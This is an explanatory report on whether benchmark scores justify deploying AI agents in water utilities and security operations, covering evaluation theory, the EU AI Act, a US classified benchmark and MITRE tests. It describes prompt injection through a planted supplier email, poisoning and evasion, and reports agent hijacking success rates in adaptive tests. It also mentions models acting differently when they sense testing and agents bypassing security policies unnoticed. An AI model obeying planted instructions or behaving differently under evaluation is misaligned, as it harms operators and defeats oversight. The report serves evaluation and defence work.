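# Benchmark scores as grounds for deploying AI in critical infrastructure and cybersecurity

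## What does a benchmark score say, and what does an infrastructure operator need to know?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. It gives each AI system a score that people can compare with those of other systems. The US defence research agency DARPA adopted the method in the late 1980s to check whether the projects it funded were making progress, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). Today companies, government buyers and regulators also look at benchmark scores when they decide whether an AI system may run in a power grid, a water network, a bank or a security operations centre, where a team watches an organisation's computers for intruders.

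A 2001 US statute, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Drinking water is one example. *Water and Wastewater Systems Sector*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that if it stops, firefighters, hospitals, energy companies and food producers suffer too. Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as a controller that starts a pump when the level in a reservoir falls.

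### A water utility considers an AI agent

At a hypothetical regional water utility, control room staff monitor alarms from pumps, tanks and chlorine sensors, and read equipment logs and emails from suppliers. The utility is considering buying an AI agent, which is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a command line, an email account or a network controller. This agent would read the same information, work out what is probably going wrong, and propose an action to the operator on duty, such as slowing a pump, calling a technician or ordering a part. The operator would accept or reject each proposal, and the agent could not open a valve itself.

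In joint guidance with agencies from five other countries, CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) describe language models as typically working on the business side of a plant, sometimes on data exported from the control network, which is a fairly cautious arrangement. They add that operators should almost certainly not let such models make safety decisions.

The vendor's brochure gives a benchmark score, and the utility's manager has to work out what it is a score of.

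### What the number is

Most scores are averages. For a system $f$ and a set of test items $D_e$, Freiesleben and Zezulka write the measured error as

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an item (a stored alarm, say), $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ measures how far off the system's answer was. They give three conditions that together let evaluators treat this average as an estimate of the error on further items from the same source. The test items are independent of the system (its developers did not train it on them, for instance), the items are independent draws from one unchanging source, and there are enough of them.

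Suppose the vendor tested the agent on 1,000 stored alarms and it diagnosed 940 correctly. If the conditions hold, the agent should get about 94% of further alarms from that stock right, give or take 1.5 percentage points, but this estimate applies only to that stock.

The vendor's test is also static, meaning its designers fixed the items before they examined the system, and the items do not change in response to it. Every product gets the same 1,000 alarms, this year and next, which makes the scores comparable.

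Benchmarks are best at comparing models. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, in 2019 using its original method, the same models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, yet their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two products, but a manager who wants to know how many wrong proposals to expect in a month needs a reliable absolute figure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes the general problem that adoption decisions rest on numbers that look rigorous but may offer little guidance about where a particular deployment will fail.

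### Three things that go by the name of benchmark

The most common kind of benchmark measures how well a system does a task, such as diagnosing alarms or writing code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, deals mainly with this kind. Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU wrote it. Other guides cover attacks on a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps its user.

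Other benchmarks measure how well a system resists attack, and here some vocabulary is necessary:

- Prompt injection is text planted in what a language model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It is "indirect" when it arrives in a document, web page, log or email. A supplier's email might contain a line telling the utility's agent to recommend shutting down a healthy pump.
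- Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from in order to change how it later behaves. Someone who edits old maintenance records could teach the agent that a dangerous vibration is normal.
- Evasion is altering an input so that a detector or classifier misjudges it, as when a criminal modifies a malicious file and a virus scanner lets it through.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, covers all three in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but it lists more public benchmarks for some attacks than for others. It names six datasets for testing whether users can prompt a model to break its own restrictions, and one framework, AgentDojo, for testing prompt injection against agents. It reports a lack of reliable benchmarks for defences against evasion and poisoning.

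Such tests usually produce an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If 12 of 100 planted emails get the agent to make the attacker's recommendation, the rate is 12%. The rate depends heavily on how testers count. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to give an agent ordinary office tasks and planted hostile instructions in the data it encountered. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each goal and 80% with 25. The model dates from October 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success against any model whose answers vary from run to run. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists other choices that change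 the rate: which harmful goals the testers pick, what resources they grant the attacker, how they configure the system, and who or what judges success. Two rates that differ in these respects may not estimate the same thing.

Other benchmarks measure how dangerous a model's abilities would be in an attacker's hands, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in industrial software. A high score on these tests is a warning. They help developers decide how to manage the risk that people deliberately misuse their models, which is the subject of a draft in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024).

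The phrase "leading cybersecurity performance" in a brochure could refer to any of the three. The water manager needs the first two. A model that excels at finding software flaws may still obey the instruction planted in the supplier's email, which would let the attacker use that skill.

### From the score to the decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of an inference from a benchmark as

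$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

Measurements $M$ on a set of systems $F$, together with assumptions $A$, support an inference $I$. The score supplies only $M$. For the utility, $I$ is "we may switch this on", and $A$ contains at least five claims:

1. The test items represent the real task.
2. The configuration that the vendor tested is the one that will run.
3. The utility's environment resembles the test.
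4. Real adversaries behave like the attacks in the test.
5. The result still holds next year.

The claim about items is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *OWE-Bench* (2026) provides evidence of how much can go wrong. It gives AI agents long engineering tasks with some visible and some hidden test cases. Its three strongest models would score 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. On five of nine tasks whose visible cases resembled the hidden ones, the gap was at most 3.1 points. The gap was far wider when the hidden cases came from new settings. One such task was to model bearing faults in unfamiliar machines, and another was to fill gaps in satellite images of unfamiliar regions. On these tasks, the agents predicted that their work would score 75 to 82 on the hidden cases, but it scored 24 to 33. A utility with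 forty-year-old pumps would need AI to do something similar to the bearing task.

The scoring rule matters as well as the test items. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test that grades only the outcome can give full marks to an agent that bypassed a security policy or skipped a required confirmation.

The vendor may have tested a language model on its own, while the utility would run a configuration that adds an alarm database, a set of instructions, a mail connection and an operator. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats these as different systems even if they share a product name, and gives an example from legal research. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of invented content because the tools drew on authoritative databases, but researchers who tested two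 of the finished products found invented content on more than 17% of queries. The model itself can also differ between test and use. The International Network warns that a provider may serve a compressed or misconfigured version, and that aggregate results may not reveal it.

Conditions in the plant will also be messier than a file of stored alarms. Sensors fail, messages arrive late, and two faults happen at once. A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested, a problem the International Network lists among its common issues. Evaluators cannot rule this out just because the model never mentions being tested.

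Averages are weakest as evidence for the claim about adversaries. An average over test items predicts well when future items come from the same source, but attackers choose their own inputs and keep using whatever works. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when someone designs or adjusts it for a particular system and its defence. In CAISI's experiment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that the testers developed for that specific model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back while developing it.

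Finally, a benchmark score can go out of date. When the utility replaces a pump or the vendor updates the model, the accuracy measured last spring describes a system that has since changed. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this "drift" when it happens gradually. Reynolds suggests testing on cases from a later period than the development data, or naming in advance the changes that will trigger a retest.

Good evidence for every link would still not settle the matter, because the links have to fit together. Reynolds shows this with legal work, and the argument carries over to the control room. Let $B$ be an agent's benchmark score, $D$ whether its proposal is wrong, and $Z$ whether a wrong action goes ahead after the operator has looked at it. Then

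$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_d P(Z\mid D=d,B)\,P(D=d\mid B)$$

One study might show that higher-scoring agents make fewer wrong proposals, and another might measure the share of wrong proposals that operators catch. But the second study's catch rate, $P(Z\mid D)$, is an average over agents, and the formula requires the catch rate for agents with this score.

In a hypothetical example, two agents each make 1,000 proposals. The low-scoring agent makes 100 wrong ones, mostly clumsy, and operators catch 95. The high-scoring agent makes 40 wrong ones, but they are fluent and plausible, and operators catch 20. Across both agents, operators catch 115 of 140 wrong proposals, or 82%. Applying that rate to the high scorer gives an estimate of about 7 missed errors, but operators miss 20, four times the 5 they miss from the low scorer.

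### What the manager must know

The utility's main concern is operational resilience, the ability to keep delivering an essential service through faults and attacks, and to restore it in time if it stops. A utility has some resilience if its staff can keep the water running by working the valves by hand when the control software fails. Resilience is a property of the whole organisation, of which the agent is one part.

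In a fictional example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a plant operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator aims for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and false alarms rare enough not to wear out the staff, and sets no target for a benchmark score.

Accuracy is an incomplete measure even of the agent's own behaviour. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, with each task repeated five times. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail on the same tasks, or on different ones each run, and its accuracy would be the same. If it always fails on the same alarms, the manager can send those to a person, but no such rule is possible if the failures vary from run to run. The researchers also found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between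 early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally.

The manager's list, then, might look like this.

| What the manager must know | Could a score answer it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two products diagnoses alarms better | Yes | Both took the same test under the same settings |
| Whether the agent gives the same diagnosis twice | Yes | Testers ran each item several times |
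| How often it will be wrong about this plant's alarms | In part | The items came from this plant or one very like it |
| How bad its worst mistakes are | In part | The scoring rule recorded severity |
| How many false warnings arrive for each real one | In part | How rare real faults are at this plant |
| Whether a planted instruction in an email can steer it | In part | The score covers only the attacks that testers tried |
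| What data it learned from, and who could have altered it | No | The vendor's records and the contract |
| What it can read, change and connect to | No | How the utility's engineers install it |
| Whether a tired operator will catch a wrong proposal | No | A trial with the utility's own staff |
| How anyone will notice that it has got worse | No | Logging, monitoring and retests |
| Whether the plant can run without it, and how soon staff can switch over | No | Drills, and how long an interruption the utility can accept |

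Much of this assumes that the agent can affect the pumps only through a person. The Princeton researchers note that 90% accuracy may be enough for a tool that assists someone but inadequate for one that acts alone. If the utility later lets the agent adjust pump speeds itself, to take some routine work off the night shift, its benchmark score won't change, but the manager will have to go through most of the table again.

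## Why do regulators and companies rely on benchmark scores?

Most rows of the water manager's table require work at the plant, such as trials with operators and drills without the agent. That work costs money and takes months, while the vendor's benchmark score is already in the brochure. There are good reasons to start from the score, along with a few weaker ones.

### What a score saves the buyer

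Buyers usually can't inspect how a product works. The vendor of an alarm agent probably rents the language model from a larger company, which keeps the model's training data and inner workings secret. Even with full access, a utility's engineers could not predict from the model's billions of parameters how it would handle a chlorine alarm. Buyers of security software have the same difficulty. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, from Forrester, a firm that advises companies on technology purchases, describes security products as sometimes "a black box" and outside tests as valuable because they make such products a little less opaque.

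An outside test is also cheap when many buyers share it. Suppose $n$ buyers each want to compare $m$ products. A proper trial of one product at one site costs $t$, while a common test costs $C$ to build and $c$ to run on each product. The common test is cheaper overall whenever

$$C+mc<nmt$$

Suppose 200 utilities are each considering the same five AI agents. At hypothetical prices, trying one agent at one utility costs $50,000, building a common test costs $2 million, and running that test on one agent costs $20,000. Trying every agent at every utility would cost $50 million, while the common test would cost $2.1 million. The common test is cheaper because it examines each agent once, away from any particular plant, so it leaves out the local details that determine how often an agent will be wrong at a given plant.

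Benchmarks are also quicker than plant trials, and new models come out faster than a plant can try them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project between CAISI and Britain's AI security institute, gave results a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Testers could compare the two models directly because both had attempted the same 41 tasks in ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. If a plant had begun a three-month trial of GLM-5.2 on its release day, both Kimi K3 and Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2 would have come out before the trial ended.

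Because the two institutes were working in haste, they estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from that single benchmark. Their estimates for other models drew on more tasks and more kinds of task, so the estimate for Kimi K3 had a wider margin of error.

Government buyers also want consistency and speed. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, agreed to work with CAISI on testing AI before agencies use it. GSA wanted clearer, more consistent tests and faster adoption of AI by agencies. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that CAISI would "select and interpret benchmarks" and carry out hands-on testing. CAISI's own announcement (2026) also includes tools for measuring how systems perform after deployment, so the planned evaluation covers more than benchmark scores.

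A benchmark score is also easy to write into a contract or a rule. Both sides, and later a judge, can check whether an agent scored at least 90% on a named version of a test with specified settings, whereas they could argue over whether the agent is "resilient". But a vendor whose payment depends on one number will work to improve that number. If the contract specifies the share of alarms the agent must diagnose correctly but not how bad its mistakes can be, the vendor's engineers have little reason to spend a month preventing the rare mistake that drains a reservoir.

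Managers may also rely on benchmark scores because they could have to justify their choice at an inquiry after a failure. A manager who bought the highest-scoring agent on a recognised test can give a conventional reason, while one who chose a lower scorer after a good trial at the plant may have a better reason but has more to explain. This motive is hard to document because few managers would put it in writing, and it is uncertain how much weight a court would give a benchmark score. People who run tests seem to know that buyers want something like a certificate. In Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Wen Masters, a vice president at the non-profit MITRE, compares its tests of security products to the certifications that builders and manufacturers earn.

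### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Most of the requirements in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Article 15* sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems in separate paragraphs.

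Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of all three, which the system must maintain throughout its life. It gives no figure.

Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage "the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", working with bodies such as metrology institutes, which keep measurements consistent between laboratories. This is a mild duty, and nobody has to take or pass a benchmark. The paragraph mentions measuring accuracy and robustness but doesn't name cybersecurity.

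Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must state the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. Article 13, which covers the instructions in general, also requires the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) tested it. But Article 13 mentions metrics only for accuracy. The utility's manager can therefore count on a number for accuracy, but may get only a description of robustness and cybersecurity.

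Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the systems or their surroundings, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. At the waterworks, a broken sensor might report an empty tank as full, or an operator might type in the wrong pump. The paragraph gives redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve this resilience. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs return as inputs and make it worse, as could happen with an agent that learns from maintenance records it wrote itself.

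Paragraph 5 requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning, evasion and tampering with ready-made components (which the Act calls model poisoning).

A provider could thus declare 94% accuracy quite truthfully under paragraph 3 and still break paragraph 5, if its agent were easy to poison.

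### When the rules apply, and to whom

Article 15 doesn't bind anyone yet. The duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the duties were delayed because the necessary standards and support had to be in place first. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built as a safety component into products covered by their own EU safety laws.

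According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are now in force, and an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private companies can therefore benefit from buying early. A privately owned water company that installs an agent in the autumn of 2027, for example, could run it for years without Article 15 ever applying.

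The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to Orrick, a system must now be intended for "preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety" to qualify. AI that only assists users, improves performance or makes a service more efficient doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger people.

Whether the water agent counts as a safety component may depend largely on how the vendor describes it. An agent sold to catch dangerous chlorine levels looks like a safety component, while one sold to schedule pump maintenance looks like optimisation, even if both run on the same model. The maintenance agent would still count if its failure could put people at risk, but the vendor makes the initial judgement and has an interest in deciding that it couldn't.

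Article 15 mostly doesn't cover security tools. Under Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components in critical infrastructure. Recitals guide interpretation and aren't binding by themselves, but this one is clear enough. AI that only monitors the utility's computers for intruders would normally not have to meet Article 15's requirements as a safety component. Other EU laws on product and network security may still cover it. Even so, it is odd that the Act explicitly requires resistance to poisoning and evasion but mostly doesn't apply this requirement to the systems that attackers have the most reason to fool.

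### The draft standard

Standards will supply the technical detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one for paragraph 5, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. In May 2026 it reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. The public listing gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, less than eleven months before the first deadline.

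Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product made to that standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. This presumption of conformity gives a vendor legal protection if its product later fails. The draft standard doesn't carry this presumption yet.

The draft looks more like a programme of work than a benchmark. A provider would describe the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decide which risks matter. The draft then lists measures, from prevention to control, for each of data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A clause of about a page covers threats to generative models, including language models.

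The clauses on testing cover much more than a static test. They include resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests with explicit assumptions about what the attacker knows, and red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find ways to make a system fail. They also include acceptance criteria and name the points in a system's life that trigger tests.

According to its introduction, the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks or cover the ordinary security of the underlying servers and networks. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider may use another measure and justify it in the documentation. It is still unclear how much of this will depend on numerical thresholds, but any that emerge will be influential because vendors and their lawyers will cite them.

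### The American order and its classified benchmark

In the United States, a benchmark already has an official role. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

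The order pairs the benchmark with a voluntary framework, under which developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The order also promotes the use of such models. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for federal, state and local government and for organisations that run critical infrastructure, including local utilities, small community banks and hospitals in rural areas. The water utility could be one of these organisations. The tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate", so officials may help a small hospital get a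 model that has been labelled a potentially dangerous hacking tool.

A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender, who can fix them first. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the AI company Anthropic discovered its model Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic delayed publication and shared a preview with 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so that they could start repairs.

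But the benchmark measures offensive ability. According to Breaking Defense, its purpose is to judge whether a model could be a dangerously powerful tool for hackers, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the finished framework in similar terms. If the utility uses such a model to test its own network, the label is a good reason to expect that the model will find weaknesses. It isn't evidence that the model will resist prompt injection or probe the network without shutting down an old pump controller.

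The published test of Kimi K3 shows that a test can be useful for assessing a model's potential for harm but much less useful for deciding whether to deploy it. Besides ExploitBench, UK AISI and CAISI used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The institutes note that the simulation has no active defenders and does not penalize actions that would set off security alerts. That is fine for estimating how much harm a model could do to a weakly defended network. But a hospital that wants to run the model on its own systems cares a great deal about unwanted side effects, which the test does not penalize.

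The institutes also switched off the outer safeguards on American models with private weights, to measure the models' maximum ability. The public versions run with those safeguards on, so the hospital would probably never use the system that was scored.

Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI* that access to a powerful model won't make a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team safer. Someone has to build tools that fit the hospital's work and test them in realistic conditions. Christopher Covino, also at the institute, thinks operators will come to trust AI only through real-world testing. He suggests that the Department of Energy's national laboratories take the lead, since they have test facilities for operational technology. CISA has reason to read "where appropriate"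 narrowly, because its own guidance on language models in such settings is cautious.

### A test that outsiders can't examine

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can choose whether to hand over a model only after the NSA has applied a label they can't refuse. Breaking Defense quotes his warning that the agency applies it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order does let officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the officials decide whether to do so.

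Mingyan Liu makes a more technical criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners. Liu proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the benchmark, and that NIST publish criteria for partners.

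There are good reasons to keep the tests and their results secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train on them, and the scores would no longer be evidence of how models perform on new tasks. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could also tune its model to fall just short. A classified test can include unrepaired flaws in real software, which would be reckless to publish, and criminals and foreign governments could use published results to decide which models are worth stealing. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks for more openness, but he shares the aim of securing critical infrastructure and worries that adversaries will steal the technology.

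These are good reasons to hide the questions and some of the answers, but weaker reasons to hide what kind of ability the test covers or how many errors it makes. Liu's proposal would keep the tasks secret and still let someone other than the NSA look for errors, though it would take more time and money.

The order gives the government up to 30 days with each model, and a ready-made benchmark fits into that time much better than a field trial does. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it, saying that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying releases. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time that companies allow them.

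So far the public knows little about the result. The White House met its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose what the framework contains or when companies would use it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the government later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The deputy director of the NSA has described the agency's role without naming the companies that take part, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*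 (2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell whether a score from this benchmark has led a hospital, bank or utility to adopt a model.

### Did CAISI stop publishing evaluations?

Some official scores are still public, but fewer than before. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the reported reason was officials' growing worry that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Budd's letter of 30 June asked the White House to let the centre publish again. By November an Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

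CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has not listed an assessment of any new American model since June. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Its list of updates, on the website of its parent agency NIST, also has an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and draft guidance that is open for comment until February 2027. The published reports use American models as points of comparison for Chinese ones.

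The water utility can read an official account of how well a Chinese model's safeguards hold up, including the finding that GLM-5.2 seemed potentially more resistant to agent hijacking than other open-weight Chinese models. An official account would be more useful for the American models that the order may make available to the utility, but for those it depends mainly on the developers' own figures.

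Those figures usually appear in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model. System cards often report the share of prompt injections that succeeded against the model, with and without extra protections. Developers choose the tests and the attacks, though some bring in outside testers. A system card is also partly a sales document, since companies that want to connect a model to their email and files will look for a low success rate.

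### How vendors of security products use scores

Security vendors have years of experience with public tests. The best known is MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations: Enterprise, which an engineering director at the security company CrowdStrike called the "Olympics of cybersecurity". ATT&CK is a catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. Most of the products tested watch an organisation's computers and raise an alarm at signs of an intrusion, and many rely on machine learning to decide what looks suspicious.

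Each year, MITRE's staff pick real groups of attackers, study how they work, imitate them on a specially built network and record what each vendor's product detects or blocks. Vendors take part voluntarily. MITRE designs a new test every round, and its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, warns against reading the results as a year-to-year trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

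MITRE publishes detailed results but does not rank the products. It says the aim is to let organisations work out which product fits their own needs. Vendors simplify the results. Palo Alto Networks, for example, advertised "100% technique-level detections" in two successive rounds. Allie Mellen, an analyst at Forrester, advised buyers not to trust such claims. SecurityWeek quoted Mellen as saying that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only the flattering parts of its results, using settings too extreme for a real workplace, or treating the exercise as a contest.

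The settings matter because detection alone is easy to maximise. A product that raised an alarm at every event on the network would detect every technique, but the security team would soon switch it off. MITRE began recording the volume of alerts in 2024. In the 2025 round it also ran a test containing only harmless activity, and Forrester reports that three of the eleven products blocked some of it. Some products raised a handful of alerts for a whole intrusion and others raised hundreds. MITRE dropped another planned test because it was too hard to tell an attacker's changes from an administrator's legitimate ones, a problem that security operations centres face daily.

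Several of the largest vendors then skipped the 2025 round of MITRE's evaluations. Microsoft announced its decision in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Microsoft had used its results to promote its product as recently as December 2024. In Selvaraj's *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* (2025), the company said it wanted to focus its resources on an internal security programme and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) gave much the same reason and praised MITRE's work. Participation had already been falling. Techzine counts 30 vendors in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

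Clancy acknowledged that taking part requires a lot of staff time, and told Infosecurity Magazine that his team may have made the 2025 test too hard. MITRE had also stopped holding a yearly forum where it discussed the test's aims with vendors, and he planned to revive it for 2026. A product manager at another vendor cited the counting of alerts and the addition of cloud systems, which were new to many products. Igal Gofman, the CrowdStrike director who made the Olympic comparison, said the exercise had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of security. CrowdStrike skipped the 2024 round and returned in 2025, so Gofman is not a neutral observer, but a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck made a similar complaint.

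The vendors may have left because the test got harder and put their flattering scores at risk. The timing fits that explanation, but their own account is also plausible, and no public evidence settles which is right. Either way, when vendors can choose whether to take a test, the published results cover only those who expected to gain from it, and a buyer can't tell whether a missing product is worse or its maker was just busy.

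Vendors also upgrade their products for the test, which causes a further problem. A product that engineers have tuned for weeks before a known event is no longer independent of the test in the sense that Freiesleben and Zezulka require, and its score will tend to overstate how well it performs in ordinary use. Clancy presents the upgrades as a benefit, and they may well be one, since the attackers in the test are real.

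### How much do buyers depend on the scores?

There is less evidence that regulators and companies rely on benchmark scores than the marketing suggests. Vendors' advertising of scores and governments' testing are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that a particular utility or bank chose a product because of a score. Vendors wouldn't spend so much on MITRE's test unless they thought customers noticed the results, but that only shows what vendors believe, and three of the biggest decided in 2025 that they could do without it.

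Forrester, whose analysts regularly talk to buyers, reports that many security practitioners struggle to interpret MITRE's results because there is a lot of data and MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better. Some of these buyers may rely on the vendor's claim of "100%", and others may ignore the test. A survey asking whether independent tests matter would not separate the two groups, because nearly everyone would say yes. Purchasing records would be more useful if they showed which scores the buyer asked for, what else it looked at, and whether it ever turned down the top scorer.

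## Do cybersecurity benchmarks measure the work they are named after?

The names SecEval, CyberMetric and SecBench suggest that these benchmarks measure security work. A bank that wants a language model in its security operations centre might therefore take a high score on any of them as evidence that the model can do an analyst's job, which is to read alerts, decide which ones matter, and act on them. Whether the score is evidence of that depends on the test's construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly.

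### What reviewers found in 445 benchmark papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest check on construct validity in this field, *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

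For each benchmark, the experts recorded the ability it was meant to measure, the task used to test that ability, the scoring method, and what the benchmark's creators claimed from the results. For example, a well-known mathematics benchmark is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. It asks models to solve schoolchildren's word problems and gives credit only when the final answer matches exactly.

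Almost every paper had a weakness somewhere in this chain. About 78% defined the ability they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12%, all the test items came from data chosen because it was easy to get. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

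These percentages are approximate because they depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, four of which matter especially for security tests. Designers should define the ability precisely and measure its parts separately. They should keep unrelated skills out of the score, such as giving an answer in an exact format, which 21% of the benchmarks required. They should choose items that represent the whole task, and they should report the limits of any data they reuse. The reviewers' example of reused data is a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles harder numbers.

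The review included no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), who audited eight in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. Their audit covers 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, mostly about security knowledge, software flaws and reports on attackers. It leaves out intrusion-detection datasets and prompt-injection benchmarks.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

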